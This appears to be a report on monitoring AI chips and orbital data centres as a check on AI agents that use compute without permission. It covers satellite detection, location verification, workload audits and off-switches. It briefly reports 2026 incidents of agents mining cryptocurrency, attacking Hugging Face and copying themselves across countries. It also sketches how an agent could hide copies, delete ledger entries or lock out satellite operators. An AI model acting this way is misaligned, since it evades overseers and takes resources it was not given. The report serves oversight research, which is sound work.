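Most of what outsiders know about the incidents of 2026 comes from the companies whose agents caused them. Tracking the chips that agents run on offers a more independent check, because somebody has to sell, house, power and cool them. Governments have other reasons to track chips. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced ones to China, and researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit the computing power anyone can use to train AI. Most tracking methods were designed for these purposes, not to catch an AI system that uses chips without permission.

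In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) imagine an agreement under which inspectors monitor every group of chips above a certain size. They divide enforcement into three problems: tracking newly made chips, finding existing undeclared chips, and making sure that nobody uses monitored chips for forbidden purposes. They had governments and companies in mind, but the division also works for AI systems. For example, an agent that runs unapproved jobs in its developer's data centre is misusing monitored chips, while a copy of a model on a forgotten server is using undeclared ones.

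Koopmanschap and Barten judge that tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones remain technically feasible even for small groups of chips. Finding hidden chips gets much harder as the groups shrink. All eight proposals for international agreements that they compared include ways to monitor declared chips, but two include no way to find hidden ones. Their analysis leaves out legal, commercial and political obstacles, which might stop such a system well before technical limits do.

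### What sales records show

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to the memory. A regulator with access to these companies' records could trace each chip from the factory to the data centre.

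Existing chips are harder to locate. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, but the buildings it identified house only 15% of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. Of the 4.5 million chips it did not trace to a specific company, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but it is still enough to run 125,000 copies of a model at eight chips per copy.

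Sales records are also least reliable when someone wants to hide a chip. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes how smuggling usually works. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a third country such as Malaysia, then relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company disappears, and the official record still places the chips in that third country.

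### What a data centre looks like from outside

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI treats cooling equipment as the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. It combines satellite images with permits and company documents.

An analyst can also use the cooling equipment to estimate a site's power. Suppose that an image shows four air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on a roof or a concrete pad. Each typically has a capacity of a few hundred tons, where a "ton" is an old unit equal to about 3.5 kilowatts (kW) of heat removed. At 300 tons each, the four chillers can remove

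$$4 \times 300 \times 3.5\ \text{kW} = 4.2\ \text{megawatts (MW)}.$$

Cooling of about 4 MW is enough for some 4,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about 1 kW per chip including its share of the server. But the capacity of each chiller is a guess. The site can remove only 2.1 MW if each chiller's capacity is 200 tons and one is a spare, or 5.6 MW if it is 400 tons and all four run. The image also shows only how much heat the site could remove, which may be much more than the chips produce on a given day.

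Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the visible signs fade as a site gets smaller. They measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
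| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Commercial buildings of all kinds |

A site with 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres, and a row of tall cooling towers looks out of place beside a building that small. One with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the same cooling equipment can serve more H100-equivalents over time.

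The best available test of satellite detection is small. Joshua Clymer built an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, of 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses don't establish a minimum detectable size, because a method that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

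Searching for cooling towers would also produce false alarms. About 3% of smaller US commercial buildings have one. At that rate, a country with five million such buildings would have 150,000 candidates, so an analyst would have to look at how the towers are arranged and how large they are relative to the building as well.

An electricity company can look for customers whose demand stays high and steady day and night. This narrows the search, but smelters, paper mills, cold-storage warehouses and cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. An owner who generates power on site can avoid the electricity meter.

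Network traffic reveals very little from outside the building, because the chips' constant exchange of results during training runs over cables inside it. The outside connection carries only occasional transfers, such as new data, and the operator can disguise these or cut the connection. Vibration or sound sensors can help confirm that an underground site exists, but only if someone already suspects the location and places them nearby.

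Koopmanschap and Barten consider sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents mostly detectable by satellite unless they are deliberately concealed. They can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. One of the eight proposed agreements would monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s, 1/625 of the size that satellites detect reliably.

These methods are far too coarse to find an AI system that copies itself. The model that spread through four countries in the Palisade experiment could run on a single chip. Ten thousand copies of it in one building would be near the limit of what satellites can detect. If the copies were spread over thousands of ordinary server rooms, satellite images would show nothing unusual.

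### How a chip can prove that it is nearby

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre they know about, but a visit shows only where the chips were that day. Video inspections cost less but are easier to fake, for instance with AI-generated footage, as IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out. Satellite navigation is also a poor alternative. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often can't get through a data centre's walls, and that people can fake them to make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

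Delay-based location verification uses the time a chip takes to answer a message. It requires a trusted server at a known place, called a "landmark", and a chip with a secret cryptographic key that the manufacturer built in.

1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, such as a new random number, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key and sends back the answer.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered.
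4. The landmark calculates the greatest distance that the signal could have travelled in that time.

If the round trip takes time $t$ and signals travel at speed $v$, the chip can be no further away than

$$d_{\max} = \frac{v \times t}{2}.$$

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond through optical fibre and 300 km in a vacuum. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the sender if the signal went through fibre, and within 1,500 km whatever path it took. The larger figure is safer against someone trying to cheat, who might send part of the signal by radio, which is faster than fibre.

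Even if signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, a chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within 13 milliseconds must be less than about 2,000 km away, which is too close to be in mainland China or on the Chinese island of Hainan. A chip in Hanoi, roughly 150 km from the Chinese border, would have to answer a landmark in the same city within about one millisecond to show that it is outside China. Cables rarely run straight, equipment along the way adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the upper bound on its distance, so the method works much better for chips that are far from the border in question.

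Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, a figure it attributes to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 32 km and back through fibre, so the whole exchange, including the signature, would have to be that fast to give so tight a bound.

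Delay can prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far away, because the chip's owner can slow its answer but can't make the signal travel faster than light. If the landmark is in Singapore, a chip in Shanghai can't answer quickly enough to pass for one in Singapore, but the owner of a chip in Singapore could easily make it appear to be in Shanghai by delaying its answers. Replaying recorded answers doesn't help an owner cheat because each challenge is new. Forwarding challenges from a computer next to the landmark to a distant chip doesn't help either, because forwarding takes time.

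A slow answer, or no answer, may mean that the chip is in another country, but the chip may also be switched off or behind a congested network. The method can't find a missing chip, so a rule based on it has to require the owner to prove that the chip is where it should be. The method also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. Anyone who extracted the key could use it to answer from a computer in the approved country while the chip worked somewhere else.

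The method appears cheap. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate that the system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The estimate of less than $1 million presumably assumes fewer new servers. A demonstration on H100 chips used existing servers from Google's cloud service, so the landmarks may not need new hardware.

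### What Nvidia's software reports

Nvidia already sells chips that can sign statements about their identity and state, which is called attestation. Its Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, uses attestation to help owners look after large numbers of chips. The owner installs a small program on each server, and the program sends data on power, temperature, use and errors to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia describes the program as read-only, meaning that it can't change the server's settings.

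For attestation, the software collects measurements from the chip, such as its firmware version. The chip signs them with a key that Nvidia can verify, and another Nvidia service compares them with expected values. The check runs daily or on demand and returns a pass or a fail. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered the measured parts, but it doesn't show where the chip is.

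Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the software estimates location from the chips' data and from network delay. Nvidia's technical description doesn't explain how this works, so it is hard to judge how well the estimate would hold up against an owner trying to falsify it. Attestation is available only for Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence can monitor H100s but not attest them. The demonstration of delay-based verification used H100s, so this limit seems to come from the product rather than the chip.

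On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the software would verify the chips' identity and location for audits by the US Commerce Department, and Nvidia would also check customers' sites after delivery. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not announced when the requirement starts, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to companies that refuse. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* also found no penalties.

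Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count. The share should rise once the requirement takes effect, and honest customers have a reason to cooperate. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes an executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia who would install the software if it helped his customers get approval for chips.

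Smugglers have no such reason, and the software can't report on chips unless their owners install it. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes a TechCrunch report that the software "cannot unilaterally identify smuggled inventory". The article also says that the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed it had shipped servers with Blackwell chips, reportedly found in Shanghai, to a customer in Malaysia.

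A daily location check could have exposed that diversion. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip there could not respond to a landmark in Singapore in less than 25 milliseconds. But the first sign would probably have been missing responses, because a smuggler would be unlikely to connect the servers to the check. Detecting missing responses requires a list of every chip and where it should be, which is one reason IAPS recommends combining delay-based checks with a central registry.

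Accounts differ on who sees the data. TechCrunch reports that the software doesn't send data directly to Nvidia, but Nvidia describes a program that sends data to Nvidia's cloud service. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer, so the customer may control what Nvidia's staff can see. If so, an auditor who gets the data from the customer must check that the customer hasn't left out any chips.

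### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make some of these checks mandatory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a House version. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would require high-performance AI chips to have a security mechanism before export and require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

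The bill doesn't prescribe a method. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* notes that chipmakers could use software, hardware or on-site inspections. Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, also lists sworn declarations and systems in which the chip reports its position when it connects. It says the position-reporting systems are the hardest to evade and, according to CSET, the cheapest. A sworn declaration from a shell company proves very little, so a chipmaker could comply with a lenient version of the rule without learning where its chips are.

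Industry groups object that the technology is not ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. Several groups had earlier sent a letter asking for a full review of technical feasibility before any law. Critics also doubt that the bill's original 180-day deadline could be met, since major changes to a chip's design take two to three years.

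Supporters reply that the chips need no redesign. Transformer quotes James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, who says Nvidia's own documentation shows that its processors already contain the necessary key. By one IAPS estimate, the system could be running in as little as six months. CAIS Action Fund, a group that campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on H100s. It also complains that the industry demands proof at global scale but opposes the deployment that would provide it. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, though they never put this in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reports, citing two unnamed sources, that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips.

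The supporters have the better case on basic feasibility, because the physics is simple and the prototypes show that existing chips can sign challenges. But neither the prototypes nor Google's system, which tracks chips in Google's own data centres, shows how the method would perform against owners who want to cheat. Nobody has published the rate of false alarms across a large number of foreign sites, and even a low rate could be a burden. If one in a thousand compliant chips failed its daily check, a fleet of a million would produce 1,000 false alarms a day. A requirement that began with a few large sites would answer the industry's question faster than another review.

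The bill came close to becoming law in December 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet released or passed the final version of this one. The measure would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced chips sent abroad have a mechanism for tracking location or monitoring inventory, but it would not let anyone switch off a chip found in the wrong place.

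### What the chips are computing

Location checks would have found nothing wrong in the incidents of 2026. The chips that ROME used for cryptocurrency mining were in the data centre where its developers were training it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while running on chips that OpenAI was using for its own tests. Like export controls, location checks are mainly meant to keep chips out of restricted countries. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that a chip's location doesn't even show which company is using it, since customers can rent it from abroad.

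Workload monitoring would add information about what the chips compute. The simplest version measures power use and network traffic inside the building. When many chips train one model, they exchange results at regular intervals, so the traffic between them follows a regular pattern. Chips that answer users' questions work in smaller groups, and their load varies with demand. Cryptocurrency mining needs almost no exchange between chips, so this kind of monitoring might have detected ROME's mining.

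An agent that used spare chips to run another copy of itself would be much harder to notice. At an AI company, the copy would look like any of thousands of legitimate jobs. To tell them apart, an inspector needs to compare what the company says it ran with what the chips did.

An inspector can check what a developer says it ran by repeating part of the training. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model's weights and records the data used between them. The inspector picks an interval at random, repeats the training from the saved weights and checks that the result matches the next saved copy closely enough. Repeating 1% of the intervals adds about 1% to the total computation. Researchers have also proposed cryptographic proofs that would let a developer show what it ran without revealing the model or the data.

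Rerunning the declared work shows that the company did it, but not that it did nothing else. The inspector also has to check that this work accounts for all of the chips' time, and even a small error in the accounting could hide many running copies of a model.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that cameras, power and network sensors, mechanisms on the chips and reruns of workloads would together be enough to prevent violations at monitored sites. They are confident partly because inspectors could, as a fallback, cut the power without having to understand the workload. The methods that would let permitted work continue are less mature. Researchers have proposed them but still have to settle the details and lower the cost, and they don't yet know whether sensors outside the chip can make up for security features that older chips lack.

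Workload monitoring also meets more resistance than location checks. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, written from the perspective of the technology trade group ITI, objects that a later version of the bill raises the possibility of "workload verification methods". The group fears that foreign customers would stop trusting American chips if cloud providers had to tell the US government what tasks they ran. Customers have a reasonable interest in keeping their work private. A monitor could protect some of that privacy by reporting only broad categories, such as training or cryptocurrency mining, but it would then miss more misuse.

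Owners could do some of this without a new law. Fleet Intelligence already records how busy each chip is and lets owners set an alert for underused chips, which waste money. An owner worried about unauthorised jobs would also want an alert for chips that are busy when no work is scheduled on them.

### Who started the job

A training run uses the same power and produces the same traffic whether an engineer or an agent starts it. Workload monitoring can therefore show that a data centre is training a large model, but not whether a person decided to train it. Attestation has the same limit, because a signed report can confirm that a chip's software is intact even while the chip carries out instructions from an agent that should not have had access to it.

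The operator's own records, such as the compute ledger suggested earlier, contain the evidence of who gave the order. Chip monitoring could make such a ledger harder to falsify. If every signed report included the chip's current job number, an auditor could compare the reports with the ledger to find jobs that appear in only one. An agent that deleted its entry from the ledger would then also have to alter a report signed by the chip. The comparison would still not expose an agent working under an employee's name.

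## Computing in orbit

An orbital data centre is a satellite or group of satellites that carries AI chips and processes data in space. Inspectors who can't work out what a data centre on the ground is computing can still have its power cut. They would lose that fallback in orbit, where the chips run on sunlight and nobody can walk up to them. On 25 November 2026 the US government authorised the rocket company SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. The orbital data centres launched so far are tiny.

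### Satellites already in orbit

Starcloud, an American startup, launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025. Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan* reports that China put a satellite called Supercomputing-1 into orbit in September 2026. Google launched a test satellite for its Project Suncatcher that October. The Google satellite carries four of the company's own AI chips and has 1,000 watts of solar power, about enough for one H100.

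The small model that copied itself across four countries in the Palisade experiment runs on a single chip, so it could probably run on the one aboard Starcloud's satellite.

All larger projects are still plans. Starcloud wants to launch its second spacecraft in 2027, and Intel proposed a two-tier network of data-centre satellites in August 2026. Bloomberg (2026) reports that Jeff Bezos' company Blue Origin has asked for permission to launch its own and is waiting for an answer. SpaceX's Starmind network is by far the largest of these plans and the first to have a US licence.

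### What the FCC authorised

SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026 for approval of a constellation of one million orbital data center satellites. It applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio transmissions of US satellites. The FCC's approval covers only specific radio links for backup, emergency telemetry, tracking and command, according to TechRadar's *'This will be a great asset to America and the world'*, though Jewett (2026) calls the approval sweeping in *FCC Approves SpaceX’s 1-Million Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. SpaceX plans to send nearly all other traffic by laser.

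The order (DA 26-1273) sets four deadlines, listed in IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026). The last column below assumes 120 kilowatts (kW) of computing per satellite, the figure Tom's Hardware gives for SpaceX's first design.

| Deadline (25 November) | Satellites in operation | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 1 | 120 kW |
| 2035 | 100,000 | 12 gigawatts (GW) |
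| 2038 | 500,000 | 60 GW |
| 2040 | 1,000,000 | 120 GW |

SpaceX loses the authorisation if it misses its deployment deadlines. The licence lasts 15 years from the date SpaceX certifies that its first satellite is working. SpaceX told investors in May that it could begin as early as 2028. If it certifies the first satellite that year, the licence would expire in 2043, three years after the deadline for the full network.

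Press accounts differ on the altitudes. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* and TechRadar both give 500 to 1,002 km. The Russian report *Орбита не резиновая* (2026) cites SpaceX documents that describe 998,240 satellites in four layers between 686 and 1,002 km.

The difference matters because the FCC accepted SpaceX's space debris plan only for satellites below 600 km. IBTimes UK reports that SpaceX must file a final plan before it deploys anything higher. If that is correct and the lowest layer is at 686 km, SpaceX can't yet put any satellites in their final orbits. *Орбита не резиновая* describes a looser condition, under which SpaceX needs further permission only for satellites that it doesn't intend to burn up in the atmosphere.

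SpaceX had asked to retire some of the higher satellites to disposal orbits around the Earth or the Sun instead. It submitted high-speed impact tests and argued that its solar panels, which are mostly light and flexible, would produce very little debris in a collision. The satellites' dense parts, such as batteries, electronics and engines, are more dangerous. The FCC found the evidence insufficient and put off the decision.

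### Objections to the plan

The FCC received more than 1,500 public comments. Amazon complained that SpaceX had given no details of its deployment plan or satellite design. Amazon and Viasat, another objector, compete with SpaceX in satellite communications, but the complaint about missing details looks fair, since the FCC itself found the disposal plan incomplete. SpaceX has promised to test each satellite at a lower altitude before raising it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*.

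IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026) reports that the American Astronomical Society also objected, warning that the satellites would be brighter than Starlink's and that their waste heat would interfere with infrared telescopes. The FCC considered SpaceX's promise to coordinate with the National Science Foundation sufficient. The society replied that the licence doesn't require that coordination.

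The FCC declined to carry out an environmental assessment. RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX хоче вивести на орбіту мільйон супутників Starmind*, which relays reporting by Ars Technica, reports that the commission held that emissions from thousands or tens of thousands of rocket launches were beyond its authority. The commission also relied on a policy it had adopted that autumn, under which activities in space take place outside US territory and are therefore exempt from the country's main environmental review law.

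### How much computing a million satellites would hold

At 120 kW each, a million satellites would have

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 120\ \text{kW} = 120\ \text{GW}$$

of computing. Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts (MW). Matching it would take about 7,900 satellites, or somewhat fewer, since part of a ground site's power usually goes to cooling.

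One satellite could power about 120 chips of the H100's size, enough to run 15 copies of a model that needs eight chips. One proposed international agreement would start monitoring clusters at 16 H100s, and the satellite would hold more than seven times that many. Eighty-four such satellites would together hold more than 10,000 H100s, a number that analysts can usually detect when the chips are in a single building.

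The full network would need about 120 million such chips, roughly six times the number of frontier AI chips Epoch AI has counted worldwide. Chip production could therefore limit the plan as much as rockets do.

A satellite network is less useful for training large models than a data centre with the same power, because chips that train a model together exchange results constantly, and cables inside a building carry far more data than laser links between distant satellites. Google's design for Suncatcher tries to solve this by flying satellites only a few hundred metres apart. Starmind would be better suited to running finished models, because a copy fits inside one satellite. An AI system that gained control of part of the network could therefore run many copies of itself there long before it could train a successor.

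### Heat, radiation and repairs

In a vacuum there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. A panel that radiates from both sides gives off

$$P = 2\varepsilon\sigma A T^4$$

where $A$ is the area of one side, $T$ is the temperature in kelvins, $\sigma$ is a physical constant ($5.67 \times 10^{-8}$ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power), and $\varepsilon$ describes how well the surface radiates, with 1 as the maximum.

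According to New Atlas, each Starmind satellite circulates liquid through 110 square metres of double-sided radiator, which stays edge-on to the Sun. If that figure is the area of one side and $\varepsilon = 0.9$, the panels have to be at about 48°C to shed 120 kW, a reasonable temperature for liquid that cools chips. If it already counts both sides, the panels have to reach 109°C, which is too hot. Heat from the Earth would add several degrees in either case.

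Engadget's *SpaceX gets FCC approval to deploy 1 million satellites* reports that the astrophysicist Adam Becker told AP the plan is "not going to happen", citing "basic physical limits" on radiating the heat. The limits are real, but the calculation suggests that a satellite of the published size could stay within them. Each satellite has its own radiator, so a large network is no harder to cool than a small one. The drawback is added mass, since every extra kilowatt needs about another square metre of panel.

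A second problem is that high-energy particles can flip bits in a chip's memory and gradually damage its circuits. When Google tested its chips in a proton beam before the Suncatcher launch, the memory began to malfunction only at nearly three times the dose the company expected over five years. New Atlas describes Starmind's computing modules as radiation-hardened. Flipped bits could also complicate inspection, because an inspector who reran declared work on the ground might get a slightly different result and have to decide whether radiation or the operator caused the difference.

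Nobody is likely to repair a broken chip in orbit. If 5% of a satellite's chips failed each year, about 77% would still work after five years. On the ground, a technician would have replaced the failed chips, along with any that had become obsolete.

### What launch costs imply

A chip in orbit needs no electricity from the grid, but launching it costs money. SpaceX hasn't published enough to calculate the launch cost exactly. If a satellite weighs two tonnes, that is about 17 kg per kilowatt of computing.

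At $1,500 per kilogram, roughly the lowest commercial rate so far, launching each kilowatt would cost $25,000, close to the price of the chip that uses it. At $200 per kilogram, it would cost about $3,300. Running a kilowatt on the ground for five years at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $3,500. Launch prices would therefore have to fall more than sevenfold to roughly match the cost of the electricity saved. Google's researchers reached a similar conclusion when they announced Suncatcher, and thought that launch prices might fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s.

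This comparison leaves out the cost of the satellite's solar panels, radiators and engines, and of the building it replaces. It still suggests that most AI chips will stay on the ground for some years unless permits or power connections become much harder to get there.

The deadlines also look very ambitious. To go from 500,000 satellites to a million in two years, SpaceX would have to launch 685 a day. If each satellite weighed two tonnes and each rocket carried 100 tonnes, SpaceX's target for Starship, that would take about 14 launches every day. Starlink, the largest network today, had just over 11,000 satellites in orbit when the FCC approved Starmind. If satellites lasted five years, SpaceX would also have to replace 200,000 a year to keep a million working.

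### How fast control could grow

Satellites can't build more satellites, and nobody plans to put a self-copying factory in Earth orbit like the lunar one in NASA's 1980 study. Every Starmind satellite therefore has to be built in a factory on the ground and sent up from a launch site. A government could stop the network from growing by halting launches, and it would then slowly shrink as satellites failed.

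Software could spread much faster through a network of AI satellites than on the ground, where an agent trying to copy itself has trouble finding machines with suitable processors. Every satellite in the network has them. The files of Qwen3.5-122B, the larger of the models that copied themselves in the Palisade experiment, take up about 119 gigabytes. A link running at 100 gigabits per second, about the speed of a Starlink laser, would transfer them in roughly ten seconds.

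The satellites would also be nearly identical. The worm that Guan and colleagues built had to plan a different attack for each machine, but a weakness in one Starmind satellite would probably exist in thousands. The uniformity would also help SpaceX fix the weakness, because the company could send every satellite the same update.

None of the 2026 incidents covered earlier involved a satellite, but satellites can be taken over. In 2023 a team from the French company Thales gained control of OPS-SAT, a small satellite that the European Space Agency had offered as a target for an authorised exercise. Operators also already delegate some control to software. For example, Starlink satellites steer around predicted collisions without waiting for a person.

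### Who can switch a satellite off

The company that operates a satellite normally holds the keys needed to command it. In the FCC's February public notice (FCC, 2026), SpaceX describes laser links that carry traffic between the Starmind satellites and to Starlink satellites, which relay it to ground stations. If the lasers fail, SpaceX can use the backup radio, at 28.6–29.1 gigahertz (GHz) and 18.8–19.3 GHz. TechRadar reports that SpaceX must finish coordinating with federal agencies before it uses the lower band.

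According to the FCC's notice, SpaceX asked to use these frequencies on the condition that it would not interfere with other users and would not be protected from interference by them. This arrangement is common for a link that an operator rarely needs, but it means the emergency link to a satellite has no legal priority when the normal link has failed.

Suppose an agent is running on 50 satellites without permission. SpaceX could first order those satellites to cut power to their chips, which works if the command system is independent of the computers the agent controls. If the agent can change the command keys or block the order, SpaceX could instead order neighbouring satellites and Starlink to stop exchanging data with the 50. The agent could keep computing on solar power, but it could no longer send anything through SpaceX's network.

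Isolation would remove most of the agent's influence but leave it running. It would also depend on SpaceX noticing all 50. SpaceX would own the computing satellites, the network between them, the ground stations and the rockets, so a government would need to contact only one company in an emergency. But an agent with SpaceX's administrator credentials could interfere with all of these systems.

The US government could order SpaceX to act or revoke its licence. Revoking the licence would end SpaceX's right to transmit, but it wouldn't by itself turn off a satellite. International radio rules already require that operators be able to stop a satellite's radio transmissions immediately, but they don't cover laser links or the onboard computer chips.

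Engineers could add a timer that cuts power to the chips unless a signed message arrives from the ground at a set interval, such as once a day. An agent that locked out the operator could then run for at most another day, provided that it could not forge the message or tamper with the timer. The interval would have to be long enough that ordinary faults did not trigger a shutdown. Starlink had a worldwide outage of about two and a half hours in July 2025, and a one-hour timer would have cut power to the chips on every satellite that relied on Starlink for the message.

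Any emergency off switch for computing satellites should turn off the chips but leave the steering on, because a satellite that can't steer can't avoid collisions. If an emergency order completely disabled 0.1% of a million satellites, a thousand uncontrolled objects would cross the paths of the others.

### Inspection, seizure and persistence

A few spacecraft have approached or docked with other satellites, but each mission took years to prepare and dealt with a single object. Inspecting even a hundred Starmind satellites that way would be extremely expensive, and no routine service can bring one back to Earth for examination. Shooting down a satellite is possible, but when China destroyed one of its own in 2007, it created more than 3,000 pieces of trackable debris, many of which stayed in orbit for years.

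Physical isolation has one advantage for inspectors. On the ground, a chip's owner could try to extract the secret key that proves the chip's identity. In orbit nobody can reach the chip, so hardware that an inspector checked just before launch should be in the same state years later, apart from radiation damage, though the software can change at any time.

If nobody intervened, altitude would determine how long a satellite stayed up. The thin air at 500 km usually brings a compact satellite down within several years. At 1,000 km it could take many centuries, though Starmind's large panels would shorten this. The chips would fail long before the satellite fell. An agent that escaped its operator's control in a high orbit could therefore persist until the hardware failed, which might take five or ten years, much longer than the week-long worm experiment.

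### What observers on the ground can see

A Starmind satellite would be 70 to 75 metres across with its panels open, according to New Atlas. Militaries, companies and amateur astronomers track much smaller objects with radar and telescopes, and a rocket launch is impossible to hide. Outsiders should therefore be able to count the satellites and follow their orbits. Hardware in orbit is easier to count than chips on the ground, where analysts may have to guess which air-conditioning units belong to a data centre.

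An inspector with an infrared telescope could in principle use the waste heat that worries astronomers to estimate how hard a satellite's chips are working. The radiator glows according to how much heat it is removing at that moment, whereas a cooling plant on the ground shows only how much heat a site could remove. With the figures used above, halving the load would cool the radiator from about 48°C to −3°C if the whole radiator stayed in use. The operator could distort the measurement by closing off part of the radiator or by running pointless calculations.

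An observer can't tell from the chips' heat what they are computing or who asked for it. Laser beams are narrow, so a listener on the ground would rarely pick up the traffic, and encryption would hide its content. The detection lag for an unauthorised job would therefore depend almost entirely on SpaceX's own records. In 2026, OpenAI had records of its agents but still took eight days to notice something wrong after they entered Hugging Face's live systems.

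### Checking the location of a moving chip

Delay-based location checks test whether a chip is close enough to a landmark server to be in the right country. This test makes little sense for a chip on a satellite, which moves at about 7.5 km per second and circles the Earth in about 100 minutes, because a correct result will be useless a few minutes later. The speed barely affects the measurement itself, since the satellite moves only about 75 metres in 10 milliseconds.

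To check whether a chip is on the satellite its owner claims, an inspector can calculate how the delay should change, because orbits are predictable. For example, a satellite at 700 km that passes directly over a landmark is about 3,070 km away when it rises above the horizon and 700 km away when overhead. The shortest possible round trip therefore falls from about 20 milliseconds to under 5, then increases again as the satellite moves away. The whole pass takes about 14 minutes.

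A chip on the ground near the landmark could imitate one pass by delaying its answers, but it could not imitate a whole orbit. Half an orbit later, the satellite would be on the other side of the world, and a landmark there would expect an answer sooner than any signal from the chip on the ground could arrive. Landmarks spread around the globe could therefore confirm that a chip was moving along its declared orbit.

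The challenges would have to travel directly between the landmark and the satellite. Relaying them through several other satellites would add delay and make the limit on distance much looser. Nearby satellites could serve as landmarks instead, if inspectors trusted them. Light takes only about two-thirds of a millisecond for a round trip between satellites 100 km apart.

### Is orbit a legal vacuum?

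New Atlas compares Starmind to moving a factory out of town to avoid zoning rules. The FCC's position on environmental review partly supports the comparison, because the commission treats orbit as outside US territory. Someone might conclude from this that no country's law applies to a computer in space.

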